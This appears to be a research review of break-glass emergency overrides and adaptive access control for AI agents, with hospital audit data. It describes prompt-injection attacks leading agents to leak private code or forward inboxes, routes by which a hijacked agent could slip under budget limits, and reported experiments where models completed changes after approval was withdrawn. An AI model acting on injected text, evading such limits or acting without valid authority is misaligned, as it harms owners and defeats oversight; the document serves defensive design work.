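These models were designed for people who could face consequences for misusing an override. Ferreira expects users to override only when they can justify it, provided they know that someone will audit them and act on the findings. There is some sign of this in practice. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, found that staff at a Portuguese hospital gave up 2,537 of 5,608 attempts to open restricted genetic reports after seeing the warning.

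Povey lists three ways an administrator can respond to an improper override, which are to make the user aware of the mistake, punish them, or take away the privilege. Punishment has no effect on an AI agent, which has no job to lose, and an explanation helps only if it changes the agent's later instructions or training. Taking away the privilege works, but only after the first misuse. The agent's owner may set strict limits for fear of the consequences, but the owner isn't present when the agent decides to override.

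The confirmation step also loses its meaning when a language model performs it. For Brucker and Petritsch, a user who confirms an override accepts responsibility for any misuse. A language model can generate a confirmation and a plausible reason for almost any request, including one that came from a prompt injection. In that case, the supervisor would read an explanation that the attacker had effectively written.

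An attack also changes the cost comparison. Among hospital staff, the share of override requests that are improper, q, may stay fairly stable from month to month, but an attacker who takes control of an agent can make most of its requests improper. If q rises from 0.01 to 0.9, allowing overrides is worthwhile only if repairing an improper one costs less than a ninth as much as refusing a proper one, instead of less than 99 times as much. Povey's scheme also assumes that questionable actions are infrequent, and an agent could easily break that assumption by acting quickly.

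A limit on the number of accesses suits agents better than a time limit. A 30-minute override gives a nurse time to read one record carefully, but an agent that takes one action per second could take 1,800 actions in that time. Ferreira's model can also end the override after three accesses, which would be a much tighter limit. The owner should also choose Ferreira and Lenzini's version, in which each user breaks the glass separately. Otherwise one agent could open a resource to every copy of itself that has the same role.

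Recoverability becomes more important as deterrence weakens. Povey built on a model of data integrity, which aims to prevent improper changes, and an administrator can often reverse a change. The hospital models mostly use overrides for reading, and disclosure of a diagnosis can't be undone, so they rely on accountability in place of much of Povey's recoverability. An agent's owner has to rely more on recoverability than on accountability, which is feasible because many of an agent's changes are reversible.

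Povey saw that an untrusted program could have permission to write files if the system detected its changes and could reverse them. An agent could likewise have an emergency privilege to change a firewall rule if the system had saved the old one. It could not safely have one to send an email, make a payment or read a password, because no compensating action fully reverses these. In *Controlled BTG*, Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman consider emergency overrides for connected medical devices, where unauthorised access could injure a patient and restoring the device's old settings would not undo the injury.

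### Whether an agent may hold the emergency credentials

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives agents no emergency credentials, nor any credentials of their own for making routine changes to live systems. Instead, an agent proposes a specific change, such as opening port 443 on a firewall to a particular range of addresses. A separate approval layer checks the proposal and issues a signed certificate for it. The Sovereign Execution Broker, a program that can change live systems, then decides whether to make the proposed change.

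The broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and that the request matches it. It also checks that no one has revoked the certificate, that the policy is still the same, and that the target system hasn't changed too much since the approval. It then confirms that the platform or the broker can enforce every limit in the certificate. If every check passes, the broker creates a short-lived credential and makes the change.

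An administrator revokes approvals by advancing a single counter, which invalidates every certificate issued under the old number. In He and Yu's tests, the broker began rejecting all of them within 5.2 seconds. Revocation stops changes that haven't started, but a credential the broker has already created on Amazon's cloud can remain valid, within its original limits, for up to 15 minutes.

If the broker can't reach the service that holds the counter, its stored copy of the count expires after five seconds, and the broker then refuses every request. For such failures, He and Yu let an authorised operator sign an emergency request. The broker checks the signature and a separate emergency policy before making the change. Every override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record.

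He and Yu also sketch a proof that an agent can't change a live system without a valid certificate that matches the change. They assume that agents have no access to emergency credentials, so the proof can't show that this exclusion is the best choice. But without the assumption, the guarantee would fail, because a hijacked agent could use the emergency path to avoid every check.

He and Yu also tested a prototype against nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it blocked every improper change. Because they chose faults that the rules were meant to catch, this is good evidence that the program enforces its rules. The tests provide little evidence about whether the approved changes are wise, because the broker will carry out a harmful proposal if the approval layer certifies it.

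The design is least helpful to an agent during an outage, when a quick repair would be most valuable. Failing servers may no longer match the state recorded in a certificate, and network faults may cut the broker off from the revocation service. Either problem makes the broker refuse the agent's request. He and Yu acknowledge that an outage of the broker itself blocks all changes by agents. The broker also carries out the human overrides they describe, so operators would need another means of access, or a backup broker, to make emergency changes during such an outage.

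The opposing case begins with an emergency that no person can respond to in time. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's systems at night sees a server sending customer records to an unknown address. It alerts the engineer on call, who doesn't answer. Disconnecting the server would interrupt a service, but someone could reconnect it in minutes. The company can't recover the leaked records. Here D, the cost of a wrong refusal, is large and permanent, while R is small, so acting may be worthwhile even if such alarms are often false.

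In research on delegation, Ferreira and Lenzini describe models in which users can give themselves a permission only when no one who properly holds it is present. One variant accounts for the probability that such a person is available. An owner could apply the same condition to an agent by approving one emergency action in advance, such as disconnecting a particular server. The agent could take this action only if a monitoring system that it can't alter confirmed the danger and the engineer who holds the permission had not answered within, say, two minutes. The agent could act only once, and the system would log the action, keep alerting people and have a tested way to reverse it.

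Under this arrangement, the broker could hold the break-glass credentials instead of the agent and perform the approved action when all the conditions were met, though He and Yu don't propose this. The agent could trigger the action but not choose a different server or operation. The broker's usual refusals would also need a narrow exception, because the outage that creates the emergency could otherwise block the response.

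Povey objected that programs set up in advance help only when someone has foreseen the need. The same objection applies to pre-approved actions, which can't deal with the unforeseen emergencies that justify break-glass access. If the owner can specify both the danger and the response exactly, an ordinary script could do the job more predictably than an agent. An agent is useful only where the situation requires judgement, such as deciding which of several approved actions fits the evidence, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement.

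An attacker could also trigger the emergency action by faking the signs of a data leak while flooding the engineer's phone with calls. The agent would then disconnect a healthy server. Limiting the action to one server and one use would reduce the damage, but the action would still be unsafe for a server that runs a hospital's ventilators.

He and Yu's exclusion is therefore the better default for general emergency credentials, which could let a hijacked agent do almost anything. There is a reasonable case for an exception when the action is narrow and reversible and waiting would cause permanent harm. That case rests on argument and on models designed for people, so an owner who allows the exception should first rehearse the action and its reversal, including in a false alarm.

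## Designs for agents whose access grows and shrinks

Most of the extra access an agent needs is routine, so granting it should not require declaring an emergency. Several recent designs therefore start an agent with few privileges, add more when a task requires them, and revoke the added ones when it no longer does.

In the GitHub attack mentioned earlier, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025, planted text led an agent to publish private code. Designs that adjust an agent's access have to prevent attacks like this one, in which the user's token permitted every call the agent made. As Parkinson and colleagues note, a token that could only read the public repository would have stopped the attack, but an agent can't fix a build with such a token.

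### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose putting a small trusted program, the issuer, between the agent and the systems it uses. The issuer creates and withdraws the agent's credentials within three limits. The baseline is the access the agent always has. The envelope, which the owner sets, is the most access the agent can get without a policy change. The ceiling, which the organisation's security staff set, rules out some operations, such as deleting a repository, and some combinations of access.

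The main forbidden combination comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta advises that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent's session should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The GitHub attack needed all three. Meta says an agent that needs all three for its task should work only under supervision.

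In elastic least privilege, a session keeps properties such as having had access to private data even after the access ends, because the data may still be in the agent's context. Sub-agents inherit these properties. The agent can't clear them by opening a new session, because the issuer opens one only when the owner starts a task.

Everything between the baseline and the envelope comes as a lease with a running price. Each privilege has a power, w, which the paper suggests setting at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease can last at most 60 minutes divided by its power, so an agent can hold read access for an hour but write access for only 20 minutes. The agent pays, per minute:

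cost rate = s × the sum of (h × w) over all its elevated privileges

Here s is the stiffness, which rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. The stiffness s is 1.5 when the session has one of Meta's three properties and 3 when it has two. All three would make s infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating a price. Stiffness multiplies the price of everything the agent holds, so going from one property to two doubles the total price.

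The hardening factor, h, makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1 for each new lease. In the paper's example, each earlier request adds 0.25 to h, even if the issuer refused it, and that amount halves every 30 minutes.

The agent draws on a budget that refills continuously up to a cap. In the example, the issuer accepts a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes of all the privileges the agent would then hold. Otherwise it passes the request to the owner, who can add credit usable only for the privileges the owner approved. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all elevated privileges at once.

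Budget schemes for people mostly charged for each access. This design charges for the time the agent holds a privilege, even when the agent isn't using it. The tool interface shows the agent how much of its budget each tool would use and how much its idle privileges are using, and the agent can return a privilege early to stop the charges. If the agent leases the same privilege in most of its recent tasks, an audit proposes adding that privilege to the baseline. The owner decides whether to add it, because frequent need doesn't prove that permanent access is safe.

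These rules limit how much elevated access an agent can hold over any period:

power × time held ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × length of the period + credit added by the owner

With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, the limit for one hour is 900, equivalent to read access to 15 repositories for the whole hour. The limit holds because the budget can't fall below zero and each unit of power uses at least one unit of budget a minute, since s and h are never below 1. It therefore holds even if an attacker controls the agent and the agent ignores how much budget its access uses.

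The guarantees depend on four assumptions. Every route by which the agent can act must pass through the issuer. The baseline must stay within the ceiling. Someone must have correctly labelled which tools involve untrusted input, sensitive data or outside communication. Credentials must expire with their leases, and the issuer must be able to revoke them early, within a known time. Parkinson and colleagues consider the assumption about routes the most demanding. For example, if a tool server keeps its own powerful token, the agent can take actions that the issuer never counted.

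### A repair and an attack under the same rules

The simulated coding agent mentioned earlier illustrates these rules. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to make the model's behaviour visible, not to run an experiment. The user owns one public repository, contributes to another, and has 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues in the two public repositories. Anyone can write issues there, so every session starts with the untrusted-input property.

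In the first task, the agent has to fix a failed build in the user's public repository. A careful agent leases read access to the code at 1.5 units a minute and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then leases write access as well. Anyone can see what the agent writes there, so this adds the outside-communication property and raises the rate to about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both privileges, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or about 93 units. An agent that asked for read and write access at the start and kept both for 20 minutes would have used 20 × 12, or 240 units.

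Returning access early accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, since an agent that took both privileges at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would use 144 units instead of 240. Reading first saves the other 51. The issuer wouldn't have stopped the wasteful agent, because 240 units is well within its budget. The paper's main open question is whether language models would choose the plan that uses fewer units.

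In the second task, the agent summarises issues in the other public repository, and one issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92 of the simulation, the hijacked agent requests access to one private repository a minute. Stiffness is now 3, and hardening rises from 1.16 on the first request to 2.97 on the eighth, which raises the total cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. At minute 100 the budget can't support a ninth repository. The issuer sends that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it, so the owner sees a single request for 22 repositories during what should be a summary of issues. Soon after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories.

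By then the ceiling had prevented the leak. At minute 96 the agent tried to publish through a pull request, a proposed code change that others can see. The issuer refused because the session already contained untrusted input and private data, and no budget could have changed that. It refused again at minute 125, after the agent had lost access to the private repositories, because the session still counted as having accessed them.

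The budget would have done even less against a quicker attacker. By the paper's formulas, an agent that leased the private repositories one at a time, keeping each for ten seconds, could get through all 48 in eight minutes, using about 160 units without the issuer ever having to send the owner a request. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to exposure and not to harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that any access whose misuse can't be undone either fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

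*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a design that charges for actions instead of time, which suits fast agents better. A program compares each risky action with a safe default and deducts a toll from a reserve. If the reserve can't cover the toll, the program uses the default instead. The default for a change to existing data is a dry run that records what would have changed, and the default for a large payment is a draft that waits for a person to approve it. Across four test settings, the reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so an owner couldn't copy the reserve amount from one kind of agent to another.

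The ceiling can also block ordinary work. Under sticky properties, an agent that has read untrusted text and private data can't publish anything for the rest of its session. Some programmers routinely move private code into a public repository. To do this, such an agent needs an exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the code for a separate session.

Under Meta's original rule, which is a little looser, an agent can safely start by browsing the internet with no access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. Elastic least privilege would refuse this switch because it still counts the session as able to communicate outside. Private data stays in an agent's context, but it can't leave through a closed channel, so the stricter version blocks some safe work. It does protect against an agent that used the open channel to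 set up another one, such as a script that keeps sending files after the switch.

### Approval for every widening

Elastic least privilege adds access automatically while the budget lasts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) requires approval whenever it adds access, but not when it reduces it. A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them, and the system blocks everything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool call.

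A conventional program then decides whether the proposal needs approval. It uses an SMT solver, which can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible input. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Progent applies a narrowing immediately. Any other change is an expansion, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one, and takes effect only after approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

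In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", the model proposes allowing messages only to that name, and Progent applies this restriction automatically. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this instruction leads the model to propose adding a tool for sending email, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

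The solver can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones, so Shi and colleagues let the owner choose whether to refuse all expansions, accept all of them, accept those for trusted tools, or ask a person. Only 6% of updates in their tests needed approval, so asking a person need not cause constant interruptions. If the owner accepts every expansion, monotonic confinement still formally holds but doesn't restrict the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent's updates to loosen its limits. The solver check prevents updates from loosening the limits without approval, but only the approver can stop a harmful expansion sent for approval.

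Narrowing a policy can also cause harm. When the agent looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allowed Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker had tampered with the lookup tool so that it returned the attacker's name, the policy could have been narrowed to allow messages only to the attacker. Progent would have applied that change automatically, because its solver guarantees only that the new policy permits a smaller set of calls, not that it still permits the right ones. The agent would then have sent the summary to the attacker.

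The two designs would require the owner's approval at different times. If Progent referred expansions to a person, the hijacked coding agent's first request for a private repository would reach the owner, whereas the elastic scheme granted eight such requests before requiring approval. Progent would also have interrupted the owner to approve write access during the repair, which the elastic scheme wouldn't have done. An owner could combine the designs by letting the budget cover access to public code and requiring approval for anything private.

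### Step-up and risk signals in use

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *Authorization* (2026, version dated 28 July) describes how an agent can gain access during a task. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, starts with a token that covers a few scopes, which are named groups of permissions such as reading files. If a call needs more, the server should refuse it and list all the missing scopes together, so that one operation doesn't cause a series of prompts. The client should then request a broader token, normally with the user's consent, and retry the call no more than a few times.

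When the client asks for a broader token, it requests the new scopes along with all those it requested before, so the agent doesn't lose one permission when it gains another. This matters for long tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation notes may need additional privileges as new information becomes available. But the step-up flow has no way to give scopes back, so an agent that needed to write one file may still be able to write files hours later.

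The identity company WorkOS gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead. The protocol's step-up flow deals only with missing permission, and the protocol has no standard way for a server to require a person to confirm a dangerous call that the token already permits. Authorization is also optional in the protocol, so some servers may not use scopes at all.

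Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can reduce an agent's access in response to signs of attack. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) explains that the service checks an agent's identity, risk and context before granting access. One component, ID Protection, detects unusual behaviour and assigns a risk level, and another, Conditional Access, applies the customer's policies. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* stresses that customers need both, because ID Protection alone detects risk without acting on it, and a Conditional Access policy alone has no signals to evaluate. Microsoft provides a ready-made policy that blocks any agent identity that ID Protection rates as high risk.

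This is the closest of these systems to risk-adaptive access control, but its ready-made policy blocks the whole agent, where a finer one might remove only its write access. According to Microsoft, policies aimed at agents apply when an agent uses its own identity, not when it acts on behalf of a user. They would therefore not cover an attack like the one on GitHub, in which the agent used its user's authority, though policies for the user might still apply. Microsoft also warns that in a customer's system with no policy for agents, every agent's request for a token succeeds by default.

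### Why access is hard to take back

After an issuer withdraws a privilege, many systems still accept the token that grants it until the token expires. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub can issue an app a token that is restricted to named repositories and lasts an hour. A 20-minute lease on write access therefore requires either revoking the token early or using an intermediary that holds the token and stops using it on time. Even then, copies of the old permission may remain in caches, and calls already under way will finish.

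These delays also weaken the exposure limit, because the agent can keep adding exposure until the revocation takes effect. If the hijacked agent kept access to its eight repositories for an extra minute, it would exceed an hourly limit of 900 units by only 8, but it might copy all eight repositories in that minute. This is another reason not to treat the units as a measure of harm.

Permission can also lapse between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to deploy a piece of software. After the agent prepares the deployment, the approver withdraws approval. The deployment service confirms that the software version hasn't changed and installs it. The task looks like a success, although it was no longer authorized.

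Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, from three agent products, in which an approval failed to cover what the agent did. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product treated an approval to run a script as valid even after someone had rewritten the script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, as when a user approved a command whose display left out some of its arguments. The advisories illustrate how approvals fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because 13 of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw.

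Telling the agent that its approval has been withdrawn helps, but not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks with an explicit rule allowing a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others a notice, and in others a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

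| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. The status tool helped only when the model called it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in 12. Even an agent that always checks can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check. In a further test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the approval lapsed after the model had requested a change but before the software carried it out, so the model could not react. All 28 such changes went through.

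As a remedy, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the authority for it in the same indivisible step. The service must find an approval that is still in force and names this exact change. The facts behind the approval must still be true, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the branch of work that led to it must not have been cancelled. Santos-Grueiro used a proof-checking program to verify that a service following this rule never commits a change without valid authority, as long as the policy lists every relevant fact and every change passes through the service.

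A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later revokes that second approval. Only the first approval is still in force, and it refers to an outdated version of the ticket. A service that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval for the current version would find both and make the change without a valid approval.

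A single indivisible check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. For this case, Santos-Grueiro's design has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact change, which the data service uses up as it makes the change. The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the manager revokes the original approval in the meantime. Shorter reservations leave less time for a change to go through after its approval is revoked, but they cause more legitimate changes to fail. With 16 workers sharing one client program on a desktop computer, almost no changes went through when reservations lasted a tenth of a second, about 98.6% did at one second, and all did at ten seconds. Giving each worker its own program raised the success rate at a tenth of a second to at least 95%, so the right duration depends on how quickly the rest of the system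 works.

### Access passed to sub-agents

An agent often hands part of its task to another agent, along with part of its access. Under the usual rule, which Surapani and colleagues also adopt, each transfer can only narrow the authority passed on. If a user lets agent A read and write a set of files, and A lets agent B only read them, B can't give agent C permission to write. This keeps a chain of agents within the user's original grant, but it doesn't determine what should happen to B and C, whose credentials would still be valid, if an attacker later takes control of A.

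*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates what an agent could be allowed to do from what it may do now. The delegated bound, D, is the most authority an agent can receive through a particular delegation chain, and it can't exceed what any link in the chain passed on. The effective authority, E, is the part of D that the agent may use at a given moment. Security events can shrink E and recovery can restore it, but never beyond D. Restoring access after a false alarm therefore doesn't require a new delegation.

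Suppose user U delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, and C may read and write. A monitoring system reports that A's security has deteriorated. If the policy makes writing, but not reading, depend on A's security, C can still read but can no longer write, even though its own credentials haven't changed. Events at C can also affect agents above it. If C reads a suspicious web page, the policy can put the whole branch of work into a restricted "jail" mode, where agents may, for example, read approved diagnostic files but can't write, publish or delegate. B then needs a new assessment for any action that depends on that branch, but it can carry on with unrelated work.

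If the required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the system refuses the operation. Khan and Syed specify these rules precisely but haven't measured how they perform. They also rely on other software to detect attacks, so the system doesn't respond to attacks that software misses, and a false alarm can stop a whole branch.

Narrowing privileges at each transfer doesn't stop an agent from asking a more powerful agent to act for it. An agent that can't open a file may message one that can. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority acts for one with less. The paper's defence, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases, tracks how information flows between them, and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user about them.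 Elastic least privilege reduces the same risk by having sub-agents share their parent's budget and sticky properties. A hijacked agent can't read private data and then have its sub-agent publish it, because the issuer treats both as one session. However, the issuer can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent with a different owner.

### When narrowing does harm

Progent, Agent-ZTA and Microsoft's risk policies all reduce access automatically. Progent and, usually, the Model Context Protocol add access only with someone's approval. The reason for the difference is that an owner can correct a mistaken reduction by restoring access, while a mistaken addition may let an attacker do something irreversible. This reasoning is sound when the agent reads private data or sends anything outside, but less convincing when it is keeping something running or is partway through a change.

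Interrupted work is the most common problem to expect. A user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, didn't let users approve a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one bug in one product, but people who are frequently interrupted have a reason to grant every scope at the start. Strict checks also refuse some harmless work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval was tied to a whole record, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read invalidated the approval. Tying approvals to only the relevant facts avoided such refusals, but someone has to work out which facts are relevant.

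An attacker may also exploit automatic narrowing of access. Parkinson and colleagues note that a prompt-injected agent can spend its budget to block legitimate work. They class this as an attack on availability, not safety. That is fair for many agents, such as a coding assistant that merely annoys its user when it stops working, but when an agent is repairing a hospital's network, availability is the purpose of the work. Visible prices also help an attacker, because a high price can reveal which resources are sensitive.

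The shared budget makes this worse. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every elevation, including those that other sub-agents are properly using. Suppose one sub-agent is converting a customer database to a new format while another reads support emails. A prompt injection in an email makes the second sub-agent request private resources until the budget runs out. The first then loses write access with half the records converted. The budget must cover ten minutes at the time of each request, which gives some warning, but a 15-minute conversion could still fail. Separate budgets would protect the conversion, but a hijacked agent that could create sub-agents would then gain a new budget with each one.

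Databases have long prevented half-finished changes by grouping operations into transactions, which either complete in full or have no effect. Santos-Grueiro's check works well with transactions because the service decides on authority when it commits the whole change. But many agent operations span several systems and can't form a single transaction. For example, an agent that restarts a service, updates a firewall and redirects traffic can lose its access after any of these steps.

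If work can't safely be left unfinished, the issuer could stop the agent from starting anything new but leave it a small privilege to finish or undo what it had begun. Parkinson and colleagues don't include this in their scheme, and an attacker could exploit the exception, since a hijacked agent could always claim to be in the middle of something. The owner would therefore have to specify the finishing steps before the work began, such as restarting one named service or restoring one saved configuration, and the issuer would have to rely on its own record of which operations the agent had started. Before letting an agent convert database records, for example, the issuer would set aside enough of the budget to restore the originals.

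An alternative is to give the agent a safer route that it already has permission to take. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result to a live system after the owner had secretly withdrawn approval. The protected service rejected the attempt. The instructions told agents to publish instead to a test system, which had separate approval, if this happened. The three strongest models did so in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run.

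## What audits and access logs show about emergency override

Break-glass access depends on later review for its safety. Health services have used it for about two decades, and their logs and audits show how well that review works in practice. The best-documented case is My Health Record, Australia's national system of online health summaries, which covers about nine in ten Australians. By default, any registered healthcare organisation involved in a patient's care can open the patient's record. Patients can set an access code for the whole record or for single documents. A function called emergency access overrides these codes.

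Section 64 of the My Health Records Act 2012 allows such an override in two situations. In the first, the provider reasonably believes it is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. In the second, the threat is to public health or safety, and the section does not mention consent. Access then lasts up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record emergency access function*, compared with 30 minutes in Ferreira's example.

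### Overrides with nothing to override

The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) found that monthly use of emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, or about 0.1% of all accesses. Over the same months, Australia moved from creating records on request to creating them for everyone who didn't opt out, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean staff became more careless. Only 8.2% of the uses opened a record whose owner had set access controls. If that share held in March, about 17 of that month's 205 uses had access controls to override.

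The other 91.8% were unnecessary but not necessarily snooping. A pharmacist serving a patient may have used the function on a record that the ordinary route would have opened anyway. The 8.2% doesn't measure proper use either, because it would include the misuse that patients set access codes to prevent, such as someone overriding a former partner's code out of curiosity.

Patients had set a code on just 27,215 records, about 0.1% of the total. If staff had used the function without regard to codes, about one use in a thousand would have involved a record with a code. The actual share was far higher, so some staff evidently used the function because a code had blocked them, though many more used it when nothing had blocked them.

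Software that tried ordinary access first, as in Brucker and Petritsch's model, could have prevented the unnecessary overrides. The agency would then have had about 17 to review in March instead of 205.

The agency carried out a limited review of emergency access. It had rated the function's inherent privacy risk as very high, and it asked the organisation responsible for each use to explain it in writing. Some organisations never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the Act. At the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. The agency had a written procedure for monitoring emergency access, but it didn't cover how to assess the replies. The auditors didn't examine individual records, so their figures can't show how many uses were improper.

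### Clinics that didn't know they had used it

By 2022, the organisations were using emergency access 6,557 times a year, or about 546 times a month. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies and reported the results in *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024). According to the agency's central log, all of them had used the function at least once in 2022.

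Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about their use of the function that year, 145 (65%) said they had not used it. Only 37 (16.67%) gave the right number, and 76% gave one that was too low. This is the survey's strongest finding because the OAIC could compare the answers with the central log. The wrong answers may have been honest mistakes. The person who completed the survey in 2023 may not have known what a colleague did the year before, and some staff may have used the function without realising, because it can appear as a button, a checkbox or a drop-down item, depending on the software.

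The survey's other percentages need to be read with care because they have different denominators. Of the 300 organisations chosen, 272 answered at least part of the survey. When asked why they used emergency access, 84 (31%) said they didn't use it, compared with the 65% who reported no use in 2022. More than 63% chose no reason that matched section 64, but this is weak evidence of widespread misuse because that share appears to include nearly 100 organisations that were unsure why staff had used the function or unaware that they had. Only 14 (5%) gave nothing but reasons the Act doesn't authorise. Another 65 selected the patient's consent, which can make access lawful but doesn't require an emergency function.

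These figures don't represent Australian healthcare as a whole. The OAIC chose only organisations that had used the function, and selected partly for high potential privacy risk. It had no power to assess public hospitals, where genuine emergencies are probably more common.

Fewer than 13% of organisations reviewed their access logs, and more than half of those had no schedule for doing so. Another 28% said they recorded every use of the override, but when the OAIC compared their records with the central log, all but one seemed incomplete. Of 89 organisations whose written policies covered such records, almost half kept none. The survey relied on organisations' own accounts to a regulator, so actual practice may be worse. It also prompted some of them to review their past use, including possible improper access.

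### When exceptions become routine

Overrides are far more common in some hospitals. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed logs from a hospital record system that let staff exceed their role's permissions if they gave a reason. It concluded that these overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They made up about a quarter of all accesses, and certain wards accounted for many of them, according to *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007), which covered the study's presentation.

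*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly of the same logs, in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. This can be consistent with the figure of a quarter, which counts accesses rather than records. A record opened by 20 people counts towards the half even if only one of them authorised their own access.

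Different rules for ordinary access, rather than differences in staff honesty, probably explain why override use was hundreds of times higher in Norway than in Australia. My Health Record lets almost any organisation treating a patient open the record, whereas the Norwegian system tied access to roles that often didn't match the work. The concentration of overrides in certain wards also fits this explanation, since a ward that often receives patients from elsewhere would need exceptions every day.

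The Portuguese hospital log mentioned earlier shows the same problem in more detail. Portuguese law reserves genetic information for staff whose speciality is directly related to genetics. The hospital's ethics commission and directors drew up a list of authorised users. The hospital began identifying genetic reports in its logs in November 2007, and in May 2009 it began requiring anyone not on the list to break the glass. In the 18 months before that change, people not on the list made 842 of the 1,001 accesses. In the 44 months after it, they overrode the restriction 3,071 times, while people on the list opened reports 567 times.

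Ferreira and colleagues also counted users' reasons for overriding. Users selected urgency in 40% of overrides, and in 27% they claimed that they belonged, or deserved to belong, to the authorised group. In the other third they wrote their own reason, and in just over half of those cases they claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have ordered the test. If those statements are true, the authorised group excluded people with an obvious need for the results.

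The number of attempts abandoned after the warning may overstate how much it deterred users. In 93% of those attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline. The three heaviest users of the override, who used it 394 times between them, also abandoned 268 attempts. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some people closed the window and tried again, in which case the log would show one successful access as both a refusal and an override.

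The warning may still have had some effect. Successful accesses by people not on the list rose from about 47 to 70 a month, but the number of genetic reports on file grew from 2,875 to 7,774, so the monthly rate per report fell by roughly half. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a buildup of old reports that nobody needed to read.

These logs were useful because someone studied them, but hospitals seldom did so routinely. In 2014 Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report on control of access to patient records. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and the few checks they made mostly followed requests from patients. The record systems accepted any word or character as a reason for access.

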